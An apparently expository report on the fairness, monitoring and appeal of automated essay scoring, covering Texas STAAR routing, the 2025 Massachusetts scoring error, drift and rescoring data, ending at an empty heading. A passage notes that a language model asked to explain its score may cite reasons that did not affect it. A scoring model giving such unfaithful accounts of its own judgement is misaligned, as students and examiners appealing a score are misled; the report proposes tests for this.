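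Defenders of the usual tests can reply that a match with human scores at least shows that the engine has not made matters worse. That may justify replacing a rater with an engine, but it does not justify calling the scores fair. The replacement could also make an existing bias harder to remove, because an engine applies the same deduction to every essay while human raters vary.

Developers can look for bias in both human and machine scores by comparing them with independent measures. If dialect writers who get a 4 later do better in writing courses than other students who get a 4, the test probably underrates them. In *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, ETS researchers compared e-rater's and human raters' scores with outside measures. ETS has also disputed the claim that machine scores can never predict later performance on a human-scored essay test as well as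 human scores can. But ETS has a stake in the result because it owns e-rater, and human scores on later essays may carry the same bias as the earlier human scores. Course grades have other flaws; for example, money and family support affect them. Developers should therefore use several measures that are unlikely to share the same bias.

Another method, differential item functioning analysis, compares people from different groups who did equally well on the rest of the test. If Korean speakers do worse on one speaking question than others with equal results elsewhere, the question or its scoring may be at fault. Casabianca and colleagues suggest running this analysis on the human scores and then on the engine's. A difference in both sets suggests that the engine reproduced an existing problem, while a difference only in the engine's scores suggests that the engine introduced it. Kwako, Wan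 and colleagues (2023) used the method to study gender and native-language bias in human scores and those of a BERT engine. It can miss a bias that affects every question equally, because the results used for matching are then biased too.

Subject-matter experts can also test the raters directly. They write the same answer in two dialects, with identical ideas and organisation, and send the versions to different raters and to the engine. If the rubric does not require standard English, both versions should get the same score. This method is slow, but it does not require an outside measure or personal information about test takers.

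### Missing information and small groups

Most of the other checks do need such information. Texas can link essays to school records, but researchers who work with public essays often cannot. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, could compare scores by gender, race and English-learner status because their essays came from PERSUADE, a collection that includes those details. Even a large testing company may lack the details it needs. ETS had asked speaking-test takers for their native language, but the records did not distinguish between varieties of Spanish or Arabic.

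It is better to ask test takers for missing information about their group, explain why it is needed, and keep their answers away from the scoring engine. Having a program infer this information from the essays would be circular, because the program would identify the writers whose English is most typical of their group and miss the rest.

Small groups make fairness estimates imprecise even when the records are complete. If an engine's scores correlate 0.75 with human scores and have the same spread, the SMD for a group of 20 has a margin of error of about ±0.31. Developers need about 200 people to reduce the margin to ±0.10. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the native-language groups had between 4 and 20 people. The correlation between engine and human fluency scores was 0.40 for test takers from Taiwan and 0.94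 for those from Thailand, but the 95 per cent interval for Taiwan ran from −0.16 to 0.85. The researchers rightly drew no conclusion about whether the engine was fair.

Casabianca and colleagues mention empirical Bayes methods as a partial remedy. These methods pull an uncertain estimate for a small group towards the results for other groups. This reduces the effect of chance but can understate a real problem that affects only that group. Pooling several years of data is safer if the engine and the questions have not changed.

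### Responses unlike the training essays

Some test takers, whichever group they belong to, need protection because they wrote an unusual response. An engine's accuracy figures come mainly from ordinary essays, so they give little idea of how it will score these responses.

Feature-based engines are known to have trouble with off-topic essays. Bridgeman and colleagues found that e-rater tended to overrate essays that were slightly off topic, probably because their grammar and organisation were as good as those of on-topic essays. Copied text raises a similar problem, since a passage taken from the question is usually well written. A very short answer may deserve full marks in a science test, where one sentence can contain the right idea, but not in an essay test that requires the writer to develop ideas.

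Test developers need to decide what the test is meant to measure before they build a check for answers in another language or dialect. Texas gives no points for an answer written mainly in Spanish on its English reading and writing test, which is reasonable because the test measures English. On a science test, the same rule would give no credit to a student who understood the science but answered in Spanish. Dialect is harder to handle automatically, because a program that looks for unfamiliar words may treat consistent dialect spellings as gibberish.

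An engine that compares answers with what other people have written may be least fair to unusually creative work. Haswell and colleagues describe a 2010 trial of the eGrader program on 33 essays. Its scores correlated with human judges' scores about as well as other engines' scores did, but the instructor noticed that it missed relevant ideas that were not in the course readings or the web pages it used for comparison. The developers decided against using it, partly because it seemed to penalise students for original thinking. A modern language model has a much wider basis for recognising ideas, but developers still need to test it on good essays that break the usual pattern, such as an argument in the form of a dialogue.

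### What nonsense essays prove

Critics have long used fluent nonsense to test whether scoring engines respond to meaning. Haswell and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Scott Elliott, an American newspaper reporter, submitted two essays to e-rater in 2011. One was his best effort. The other had long paragraphs, linking words and an impressive vocabulary, but was full of absurdities such as a shoe-eating television personality. E-rater gave the serious essay a 5 out of 6 and the nonsense essay a 6, while an English teacher gave them a 6+ and a 1 respectively.

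Two essays can't show how often an engine is wrong, and real test takers rarely write about celebrities eating shoes. Someone who can write fluent nonsense under time pressure probably has a good command of English. Defenders can fairly say that the engine's scores remain useful for most people and that a human rater would catch the exceptions.

The experiment is still strong evidence about what a score means. If a 6 is supposed to show that a writer can argue, an essay without an argument should not be able to earn it. The engine's high agreement with raters on ordinary essays must then depend partly on fluent writers usually making sense. Agreement statistics cannot reveal this dependence, because if one essay in 10,000 is nonsense, QWK will hardly change, whatever score the engine gives it.

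This dependence becomes a practical problem when test takers have a reason to write fluent essays that make little sense. Real GRE test takers have used memorised passages, which are a milder form of the same problem. Human raters cannot catch such essays when an engine scores them alone. A company that uses an engine this way therefore needs either evidence that the engine responds to meaning or a narrower claim about what its scores measure.

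A generative engine may well identify Elliott's essay as absurd, but that would not show that it can detect a fluent essay that repeats one empty idea. Experts can test this by swapping reasons between good essays, replacing the evidence with irrelevant facts, or reversing the conclusion, without changing the style. The engine's scores should fall by about as much as trained raters' scores do.

### What screening can do

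Many testing programmes run a separate check for unusual responses. Simple rules work well on straightforward cases. A program can count the words in an answer, compare it with the text of the question, identify its language, or measure how many of its words never appeared in the training essays. In Texas, experts gave no points to 97 to 100 per cent of the answers that the engine had flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary.

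Other flags are much less conclusive. The Texas engine also flags essays whose scores look odd, for example because its two internal models scored them very differently. In grade 6, experts gave 48 per cent of these essays no points for ideas but gave 7 per cent the full six points, so an automatic zero would have been badly wrong for that 7 per cent.

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 essays are off topic. A check that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others will flag 900 off-topic essays, miss 100, and flag 1,980 acceptable ones. More than two thirds of the flagged essays will be acceptable, so a person should read them before anyone lowers a score.

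False alarms can also be unfair to groups. If the check wrongly flags 6 per cent of English learners' essays and 1 per cent of everyone else's, learners will wait longer for their results on average, even if a person corrects every mistake. Developers should therefore calculate the rates of false alarms and missed cases for each group, using responses that people have scored without seeing the flag. These should include responses that the check did not flag, so that developers can tell how many it missed.

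## Dividing responses between engine and human raters, and monitoring both

Flagging an unusual essay helps the student only if a person then reads it, but testing programmes usually buy an engine to reduce human reading. Before the test, a programme must decide which responses people will score and whether the human or engine score will count. It must also keep checking both the engine and the raters during scoring, because either can go wrong after passing earlier checks.

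### Four ways to divide the work

In the most cautious design, a person scores every response and the engine only checks that score, as e-rater did on the GRE. If the two scores are far apart, another person scores the response. In a second design, a person and an engine both score every response and the programme averages their scores. Massachusetts uses both an engine and a person for every grade 10 essay, according to the state Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, which does not explain how the state combines the scores.

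The other two designs let the engine's score count for most responses. In one, people score a random sample to check how well the engine is scoring. The Massachusetts department says it scores essays in grades 3 to 8 this way, with people giving a second score to 10 per cent of them. In the other, called routing, the programme sends people the responses that the engine is most likely to get wrong.

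The following table shows each design applied to 100,000 essays scored from 0 to 6. In this example, one person reads each essay that needs a human score, and in the last two designs that score replaces the engine's. The last two columns show the effect of two hypothetical faults.

| Design | Human scores needed | Results are ready | Engine gives 0 to an essay worth 6 | Engine scores a group half a point low |
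|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine checks a human score | 100,000, plus disputed essays | After people have read every essay | Another person settles it | Almost no effect |
| Average of engine and human | 100,000, plus disputed essays | After people have read every essay | Another person settles it, or the student gets a 3 if there is no rule for disputes | A quarter of a point low |
| Engine alone, with a random 10 per cent to people | 10,000 | Almost at once | The 0 stands for nine essays in ten | Half a point low for nine essays in ten |
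| Engine, with a random sample and doubtful essays to people | About 28,000 at Texas's rate | After people have read the selected essays | The 0 stands unless the essay goes to a person | Half a point low for most essays |

The first two designs halve the human scoring for a programme that used to pay two raters per essay, but save nothing for one that paid a single rater. The last two save much more. The Austin Chronicle reports that scoring the redesigned Texas test by hand would have cost up to $20 million more a year. With the engine, the state hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023, when it had about 15,000, and saved about $9.8 million. The Texas Tribune reported far fewer scorers, so the two outlets may have counted different things. Since the spring reading tests alone produced 9.69 million written answers, the saving was at most about a dollar per answer.

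The last two designs also have the advantage of speed. When Massachusetts was still investigating automated scoring, officials stressed faster results as its benefit in the state Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019).

Texas uses both random sampling and routing, which sends doubtful responses to human raters. A random sample contains typical responses, so it shows how accurate the engine is overall, but checking it corrects few of the engine's mistakes. Routing corrects more mistakes, but if human raters see only doubtful responses, the programme cannot tell how well the engine scores the rest.

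### How Texas scored its spring 2024 reading tests

Each Texas reading and writing test from grade 3 to grade 10 had two short answers and one essay. One short answer was worth one point, for rewriting sentences clearly and correctly, and the other was worth two points, for showing an understanding of a passage. According to the Texas Education Agency, the scoring went as follows:

1. Cambium Assessment, the state's contractor, trained a first version of the engine on answers from earlier trials. For all eight essays, these came from a trial in 2022.
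2. When students took the test in April 2024, the engine scored every answer. It gave an automatic zero to certain answers, such as blank ones, and nobody checked these.
3. About 10 per cent of the remaining answers went to people at random.
4. Answers with a condition code for unfamiliar vocabulary or odd scores went to expert raters.
5. Answers below the 10th percentile of the engine's confidence went to people.
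6. Cambium retrained the engine on some of the human scores from the random sample.
7. The new version scored every answer again. If it flagged an answer that no person had scored, a person then scored it. Human scores always replaced the engine's.

The human raters never saw the engine's scores. Two people scored each essay sent for human scoring, and an expert settled any difference of more than one point. For short answers, a second person scored a quarter of the responses, and an expert settled every disagreement.

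An example shows what low confidence means. The engine has two models for each part of an essay's score, one trained to predict the first rater's score and one to predict the second's. Suppose they give these probabilities for language conventions:

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Students receive the sum of two ratings, so the engine calculates the probability of each total:

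P(total of 2) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.37

P(total of 3) = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.39

The engine reports a 3, but a 2 was almost as likely. A separate statistical model uses patterns like this one to estimate the chance that the engine's score matches the final human score. The confidence percentile is the rank of that estimate among those for a set of validation answers.

The agency's counts show how many answers took each route:

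| Who scored the answer, and why | Short answers | Essays | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, random check | 634,980 | 291,526 | 9.6% |
| People, unusual answer or score | 103,508 | 118,963 | 2.3% |
| People, low confidence | 1,056,934 | 531,613 | 16.4% |
| People, all reasons | 1,795,422 | 942,102 | 28.2% |
| Engine alone | 4,672,391 | 2,280,473 | 71.8% |
| Total | 6,467,813 | 3,222,575 | 100% |

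The agency also gives the engine's share as 72.2 per cent at one point, but that figure does not fit its own counts.

More than 10 per cent of answers went to human raters for low confidence because either version of the engine could flag an answer. If each version had flagged 10 per cent, the total could not have exceeded 20 per cent, but it was 24.3 per cent for the grade 7 essay, so at least one version must have flagged more than 10 per cent of those essays. This can happen when live essays are harder for the engine to score than the validation essays used to set the percentiles. A programme can therefore treat an unexpectedly high share of low-confidence answers as a warning.

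### The zeros that nobody checked

The engine gave automatic zeros to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mainly in Spanish, and answers that kept repeating the same text. It also gave zeros to essays of eight words or fewer and to essays in which at least 80 per cent of the text exactly matched the passage, question or directions. These rules applied to about 10 per cent of essays and 2 per cent of short answers, or roughly 440,000 responses in all. In grade 3, almost 16 per cent of essays got an automatic zero.

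The agency chose these rules using data from 2023 and a judgement about which responses fall short of the rubric's minimum. The word limit is easy to defend, because a student can hardly develop an idea in eight words. The copying rule is less clearly justified, because a student could write 60 words of their own in a 300-word essay and still get a zero, whereas human raters have a code for essays with no original writing.

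The random check excluded essays that had already received an automatic zero. It sampled 10 per cent of the rest, or 9.0 per cent of all essays, so the agency's accuracy figures do not measure mistakes in the automatic zeros. If 1 per cent of the essay zeros were wrong, more than 3,000 students would have lost points. Experts could estimate the real rate by reading a random sample of 1,000 of these essays, most of them zeroed under the copying rule.

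### What the Texas results show

The agency set separate agreement limits for short answers and essays. For short answers, exact agreement between engine and human scores could be at most 5.25 percentage points lower than agreement between two human raters, and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) could be at most 0.10 lower. For essays, QWK had to be at least 0.70, because the agency had no figure for two raters' agreement on the summed score to compare it with. For both, the standardized mean difference (SMD) had to be between -0.15 and 0.15. Every question met the limits on the full random sample, though one missed them for two student groups. Each row of the table covers eight questions and gives their average exact agreement and range of QWK.

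| Type of answer | Exact agreement, two people | Exact agreement, engine and people | QWK, two people | QWK, engine and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 1 point | 93.9% | 95.7% | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Short, 2 points | 75.8% | 78.5% | 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Essay conventions, 4 points | Not available | 57.9% | Not available | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Essay ideas, 6 points | Not available | 53.8% | Not available | 0.86 to 0.92 |

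These are good results, but the comparison somewhat favours the engine. The agency compared the engine's scores with the final human scores, some of which an expert had corrected, but compared human raters with each other before any correction. Cambium had also used about a fifth of the answers in the random sample, with their human scores, to train the new version of the engine.

The choice of sample determined whether one grade 10 short-answer question passed. On 1,919 answers that Cambium had kept out of the training, the engine's exact agreement with human raters was 77.0 per cent, 7.1 points below the agreement between two human raters, so the question failed. On the full random sample, the engine's agreement was 79.5 per cent and the question passed. A programme should decide before the test which sample it will use to judge questions, and answers kept out of the training are the fairer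 choice if there are enough of them.

The low-confidence answers were harder for the engine to score. On short answers, its exact agreement with people was 87.1 per cent in the random sample and 72.5 per cent in the low-confidence group. Agreement between two people differed much less, at 84.8 and 78.9 per cent. The flagged answers were therefore mostly ones where a person had an advantage over the engine.

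These figures also give a rough estimate of how much routing helped. The engine disagreed with people on 12.9 per cent of short answers overall and on 27.5 per cent of the low-confidence ones. The low-confidence group made up about 19 per cent of the answers that were left after the automatic zeros, random checks and unusual responses. If x is the rate of disagreement on the answers that the engine scored alone, then

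0.19 × 27.5 + 0.81 × x = 12.9,

which makes x about 9.5 per cent. Sending people a random 19 per cent would have left the rate at 12.9 per cent. Routing therefore put about 40 per cent of the disagreements in front of a person for 19 per cent of the work.

The benefit varied between questions. On the one-point question in grade 9, the engine agreed with human raters on 95.1 per cent of its low-confidence answers, so most of those 75,321 human scores left the score unchanged. On the grade 10 essay, QWK for conventions was only 0.38 in the low-confidence group, and the engine was off by more than one point on 30 per cent of the essays. A programme could save work by setting a threshold for each question according to the expected error, instead of flagging the least confident tenth of answers on every question.

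On the random sample, the engine's total for ideas differed from the human total by at least two points out of six on almost 10 per cent of essays. By the same calculation as above, the rate was about 7.5 per cent for the essays that the engine scored alone, or nearly 150,000 essays. The engine was not necessarily wrong about all of them, since two pairs of human raters would also differ by two points on some essays. But even with a high QWK, a large number of students could have received a noticeably different score if a person had read their work.

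The 25 per cent minimum for human scoring is partly a policy target and partly the result of a calculation about errors. In its 2024 study, the Texas Education Agency considered dropping the first version's low-confidence flags and raising the threshold for the second to keep the total at that level. In July 2026, that study was still the latest on automated scoring of the reading tests in the agency's list of reports. The public has no equally detailed study of how the engine performed on those tests in 2025 or 2026.

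### The Massachusetts error of 2025

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' essays did not seem to match their preliminary state test scores. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three of the essays. One score appeared to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

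The district alerted the state, whose contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, which Boston.com published that September. The state education department said this affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays is almost ten per district, which would be about five students per district even if every affected student had two wrong scores.

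The department described the cause only as a temporary "technical issue", which it said was resolved in early August. That could mean, for example, a lost connection or an essay that reached the engine incomplete. ClassCloud, an AI company that works with schools, says in its newsletter that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine took off points when students quoted the passage without quotation marks. This account is second-hand and comes from a company with a product to sell, but if it is accurate, the engine may also have scored quotations wrongly.

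In Massachusetts, human raters gave a second score to 10 per cent of the essays, and districts had time to report problems before the results became final. The district check worked because a teacher who knew the students read their essays. The second scoring should have worked too, because a random 10 per cent of 750,000 essays would contain about 140 of the 1,400 wrongly scored essays, and almost certainly between 110 and 170. Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10 per cent might be too little human scoring, but even a random 1 per cent would probably have included about 14 of the wrongly scored essays.

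But the sample may not have been random. Rhode Island uses the same test questions, and its human raters score answers from both states together. According to the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report*, the 10 per cent of essays sent to people were those with the engine's lowest confidence ratings and those flagged for other reasons. The report gives no live agreement figures for essays because this design produced no pairs of human and engine scores. If Massachusetts chose its essays in the same way, a faulty zero with a high confidence rating would never have reached a person, and the estimate of 140 does not apply.

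Rhode Island's engine passed its tests before live scoring began. Measurement Incorporated, which ran the engine, compared engine and human scores for each part of the essay score on about 280 to 310 trial essays, and QWK ranged from 0.79 to 0.94. But testing on trial essays cannot detect a technical fault that begins months later.

### Alarms that would catch such an error

The 1,400 essays were 0.19 per cent of the total, too few to move an average noticeably. Suppose that the average essay gets 4 points out of 7, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the engine gave a zero to 1,400 essays that each deserved a 4. Suppose people also score a random 75,000 essays, and that without the fault the human score would be at least four points above the engine's on 15 of them. The first and last rows of the table use invented starting values.

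| What staff monitor | Without the fault | With the fault | Level that would raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60.0% | 59.9% | A fall of 5.25 points |
| QWK | 0.880 | 0.877 | Below 0.70 |
| SMD | 0.000 | −0.004 | Beyond 0.15 in either direction |
| Human score at least 4 points above the engine's | 15 essays | 155 essays | 27 essays |

The limit of 27 is the expected number plus three times its square root, 15 + 3 × √15, and chance alone would rarely produce a higher count. The real errors were probably smaller than in this example, because two of the three essays in Lowell were off by only one or two points. But even if only a third of the 1,400 errors were this large, staff would find about 62 such essays in the sample, more than twice the limit. Staff should therefore count extreme disagreements separately and read each one, as well as calculating averages.

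Average scores can reveal a widespread fault, but not one that affects one essay in 500. In 2003, Connecticut officials found a widespread fault in human scoring because scores on open-ended questions were substantially lower than in the previous year's pilot (Education Week, 2004). The testing company agreed to rescore the answers.

A temporary fault may be easy to see in the hour it happens. Suppose the engine scores 1,500 essays an hour and normally gives a zero to 75 of them. If all 1,400 errors occurred in one hour, the number of zeros would rise to about 1,400, and a program could detect this without any human scores. If the errors were spread evenly over 500 hours, there would be about three extra zeros an hour, too few for anyone to notice. Staff should run the same check separately for each question, server and engine version, because a fault may affect only one.

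Three other checks cost little:

- **Compare the score with the essay and the student's other results.** A program can send a person any long essay with a zero, or any zero from a student who did well on the rest of the test. The Texas code for unusual scores would not necessarily catch the Lowell essay. It covers very short essays with high scores and essays on which the engine's two models disagree, but a long essay with two zeros fits neither description.
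- **Score everything twice.** An engine that doesn't use chance should give the same essay the same score each time. If staff run all 750,000 essays again a week later, most scores affected by a temporary fault will change. Texas already rescores every answer with the retrained engine, so a fault in the first run would mostly disappear, although one in the second run would not.
- **Never turn a technical failure into a score.** Rhode Island's system has separate codes for timeouts, system errors and unexpected characters, and each of them sends the essay to a person. This protects students only if the software recognises the failure. An essay that arrives empty because of a lost connection looks the same as one that a student left blank.

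A programme also needs someone with the authority to stop the release of scores when monitoring detects a problem. Otherwise, staff may find 155 extreme disagreements, correct the scores for those essays, and leave the same error in the other nine tenths of the essays.

### Telling a changed engine from changed raters

Human raters need the same attention. People had originally assigned 42 per cent of the more than 13,300 reading scores that Texas raised after rescoring in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026).

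In Rhode Island, about 5 per cent of the responses each rater saw were seeded. If a rater's results on these were unsatisfactory, Measurement Incorporated cancelled that rater's scores and sent the responses to other raters. Raters who did not improve had to stop scoring the question. Supervisors also reread the work of raters who seemed to be drifting, and could correct a whole group of scores that showed the same mistake.

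When the average score rises from one year to the next, staff have to find out whether the students, the raters or the engine changed. Some programmes already mix last year's essays in with the new ones to check their raters. If the engine rescores those essays too, staff can tell which of the three changed.

| What changed | Engine's scores on last year's essays | Raters' scores on last year's essays | Gap between engine and raters on new essays |
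|---|---|---|---|
| Students write better | Same | Same | Same |
| The engine became more lenient | Higher | Same | Changes |
| Raters became more lenient | Same | Higher | Changes |
| Students write in a new way that the engine misjudges | Same | Same | Changes |

Staff who monitor only the last column would know that something was wrong in three of these cases, but not what to correct.

Retraining can hide the problem. Texas retrains its engine on human scores from the current test, which is sensible because live answers can differ from trial answers that are two years old. But if this year's raters are a little too lenient, the retrained engine will score too leniently as well. The two sets of scores will still match, and every agreement statistic will look normal. The change in standard would show up only on older essays whose scores experts settled in earlier years.

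The choice of retraining data also matters. The agency calls this step "in-window", but says elsewhere that Cambium retrained the engine a few days after testing closed. By then, only part of the random sample had human scores. Cambium had 181,572 short answers but only 50,209 essays, and just 2,515 for the grade 10 essay. Two raters had agreed on the scores for most of the answers it received, so the engine had few borderline cases to learn from. The agency wants human scores sooner so that it can retrain the engine earlier.

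In Texas, the new version of the engine rescores everyone's answers, so early and late test takers at least get their final engine scores from the same version.

### When a supplier changes the model

A testing company that owns its engine decides when to replace it and can collect new evidence first. ACT (2026), the organisation behind an American college admissions test, published a technical report on how it trained and validated CRASE5, the latest version of its essay-scoring engine. The report also analyses the engine's scores for different groups of test takers and explains how the engine handles unusual responses.

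A company that rents a large language model over the internet has less control, because the supplier may replace the model between test dates or change the software around it without changing the model's name.

The usual limits do not protect test takers from such a change. Suppose the engine's scores are 0.10 standard deviations below human scores in spring and 0.10 above them in autumn. Both differences are within the limit of 0.15, so the engine passes each time. But an applicant who writes the same essay on both dates can expect to score 0.20 standard deviations higher in autumn. If the standard deviation is one point, this is like giving an extra point to one applicant in five. The limit would allow a difference of up to almost 0.30.

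The company can measure the change by scoring the same essays before each test date, as Casabianca and colleagues recommend. With 500 essays, and a standard deviation of 0.5 points in the differences between the old and new scores, the margin of error for the average change is

1.96 × 0.5 ÷ √500 = 0.04 points.

A shift of 0.2 points would be unmistakable. Staff also need to look at individual essays, because scores can rise for some kinds of writing and fall for others while the average stays the same. They should keep these essays secret and replace some of them regularly, in case the supplier uses them to train later models. Scoring each essay several times will separate a real change from the engine's normal variation between runs.

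The company should also store the model version, instructions and settings with every score. Its contract should require the supplier to keep the same version available until the last results are final. An open model on the company's own computers is safer in this respect, because no supplier can replace it without the company's knowledge. The company still has to test any changes it makes to its own software.

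If the scores shift, the company has to act before it reports results. It can correct a uniform shift by adding or subtracting a constant. If the new version of the engine ranks essays differently, a constant won't correct the scores, and the company must validate the new version or have people score the essays. It therefore needs enough trained raters in reserve. A programme that let most of its raters go when it introduced the engine may have to delay results or report scores it cannot defend.

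## Explaining scores and handling requests for rescoring

Test takers receive a score, sometimes with a copy of their essay, and have a limited time to object. They do not see the checks that the testing programme runs before it reports scores, so whether they can recognise a wrong score and get it corrected depends largely on what the programme tells them.

### What score users should be told

A useful score report would cover four things:

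- whether an engine, a person or both scored the response
- which parts of the rubric the score reflects, and which of them the engine judges poorly
- how often people check the engine, and whether anyone read this particular response
- how to contest the score, by what date and at what cost, and whether the score can go down

Texas publishes much of this in general terms. The Texas Education Agency says it uses human scores to monitor the engine throughout the scoring period, and compares this to having a second reader. The comparison is generous, because a second reader would read the same student's essay, and most Texas essays are scored only by the engine.

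A parent would want to know whether a person read her child's essay. The agency evidently keeps this information, since it could report who first assigned the scores it later raised. It could therefore state on each student's report whether a person read the essay, along with the reason for any automatic zero.

State officials also stress that the engine, unlike ChatGPT, does not "learn" from one response to the next. That may reassure people, but it leaves out that the state's contractor retrains the engine on some of each season's answers. It also does not help a parent judge whether a score is right.

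### Real reasons and plausible ones

A feature-based engine's list of weights shows how it reached a score, but a language model's explanation may not. For example, a model prompted to explain why it gave an essay a 3 may cite the lack of a counterargument. The criticism may be fair, but the missing counterargument may have had no effect on the score.

Developers can test whether a model's explanations reflect what affected its scores. They take 50 essays whose explanations mention a missing counterargument, add a good counterargument to each, and have the model score them again. If the scores hardly change, the explanation was probably wrong. It may still be good writing advice, but a student who based an appeal on it would be disputing something that did not affect the score.

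Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, proposed a way to build engines whose real reasoning people can inspect. Like Madnani and Cahill, these Stanford researchers object to treating scoring as an isolated prediction task. They considered what three groups need from an explanation. Test takers, or people acting for them, need to see whether a score is justified and find any mistakes. Test developers need to know what evidence the engine detects reliably. Teachers, officials and others who use the scores need to check that the engine covers the rubric. The researchers derived four principles from these needs:

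- Faithful: the explanation accurately describes the calculation that produced the score.
- Grounded: the calculation starts from things a person can find in the answer, such as a particular fact.
- Traceable: every later step is a clear piece of reasoning with known inputs.
- Interchangeable: a person can do any step in place of the program, and the program can continue from the person's result.

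Many existing explanations do not meet these principles. An engine might highlight the words that most influenced a score, or report a confidence level, but a person cannot use either to reproduce the score. In 2023, the US National Center for Education Statistics held a competition for engines that score mathematics answers. Several came close to human accuracy, but none met the competition's criteria for interpretability.

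### An engine whose scores people can recalculate

Kim and colleagues built AnalyticScore to show that an engine could follow all four principles. It scores short answers for their content. One of its questions asks how pandas in China and koalas in Australia are similar, and how both differ from pythons. The engine works in three steps:

1. A language model reads students' answers and extracts about 15 statements that they contain.
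2. A language model compares each new answer with every statement. It gives a 2 if the answer directly paraphrases the statement, a 1 if it does so partly, and a 0 if it does not. The model repeats this until one label has come up three times.
3. A formula adds up a weight for each label and compares the total with cut-offs for each score. The weights and cut-offs come from answers that people have scored.

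Here is an invented example with only three statements:

| Statement | Weight if absent | Weight if partial | Weight if complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas and koalas each eat mainly one kind of plant | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Pythons eat many kinds of animal | 0 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Pandas live in China | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose an answer needs a total of at least 0.8 for one point and 2.2 for two. A student states the idea about plants completely and the idea about pythons partly, and mentions China. The total is 1.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.9, so she gets one point. If her teacher argues that she stated the idea about pythons completely, an examiner can change that label and recalculate. The total becomes 2.6, which earns two points. Subject-matter experts can also see that the engine gives a little credit for mentioning China, even though the question itself mentions it, and remove that credit.

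The explanation is exact only after a language model has assigned the labels, and nobody can see why the model chose "partial" over "complete". Kim and colleagues checked these labels against those of seven people, using 50 answer-statement pairs in each of three subject areas. A small model they had trained for the task agreed well with people overall, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between about 0.72 and 0.90, but poorly on which statements were partly present. Students may most want to contest the "partial" labels, so an appeal would need a person to reread the answer.

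The researchers then tested the whole engine on ten questions from American school tests. These are some of the average QWKs with human scores:

| Scorer | Science | Reading, factual texts | Reading, literature | All ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on scored answers and given the rubric | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
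| AnalyticScore | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1, given the rubric and ten examples of each score | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

AnalyticScore did better than GPT-4.1 with examples, so an engine that people can inspect is not necessarily less accurate than one they cannot. On average, it fell 0.06 below the best engine in the study. The gap matters more on individual questions, where AnalyticScore reached the usual minimum of 0.70 on five of the ten and the trained Llama model reached it on eight. On literature, AnalyticScore was so far below human raters that a testing company should not let it score alone.

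Kim and colleagues took the needs of test takers, teachers and officials from earlier research on testing, so their paper shares a weakness with Madnani and Cahill's, which also described what people want without asking them. Nobody from these three groups tried the system. Five volunteers from a university and two of the researchers checked the labels. Kim and colleagues call for field studies and warn that an interpretable engine can create false confidence if nobody uses the explanations to look for errors.

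### Do explanations make students trust a score?

Experiments suggest that the grade often affects students' trust more than the explanation does. In 2016, René Kizilcec studied 103 students on an online course where classmates graded essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got about the grade they expected trusted the process equally, however much he told them about it. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted it less, unless they received a short explanation of the adjustment. When he also showed them the original grades and the details of the calculation, their trust fell again.

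Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Rianne Conijn, Patricia Kahr and Chris Snijders on an essay-scoring engine. Some students got a written explanation of how the engine worked, and others got a statement of its accuracy. Neither group trusted the engine more than students who got no explanation. The grade had a large effect on trust, especially when it differed from what the student had expected.

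Trust is a poor measure of an explanation, because a persuasive but false explanation might also increase trust. A better experiment would deliberately introduce errors into some scores and measure whether students who get an explanation contest the incorrect scores more often than the correct ones.

### Contesting a score in Texas

In Texas, parents and school districts can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. Rescoring can raise the score but never lower it (News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). A district submits its request online with a purchase order number and pays $50 if the score does not improve (Texas Education Agency, *Reporting Events*).

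Requests for rescoring on the reading tests have risen sharply:

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | No statewide figure | No statewide figure |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July, with reviews continuing | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | 21% |

*STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (Menchaca, 2026) reports the figures for 2026. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that superintendents had learned about the rescoring process from one another and from the media. Choosing which answers to contest also became easier. ESC Region 13's *2025-2026 STAAR Student Assessment Updates* says that district staff could download their students' written responses from spring 2026. Rachel White, an education researcher at the University of Texas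 at Austin, instead saw the increase as a sign that teachers who read the essays increasingly disagreed with the scores. All of these causes could have contributed.

The lower share of raised scores in 2026 does not mean that scoring improved. Districts that send in three times as many answers will probably include more that are less likely to earn a higher score. The state had also begun to automatically rescore some of those most likely to earn one.

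### The districts' case and the state's defence

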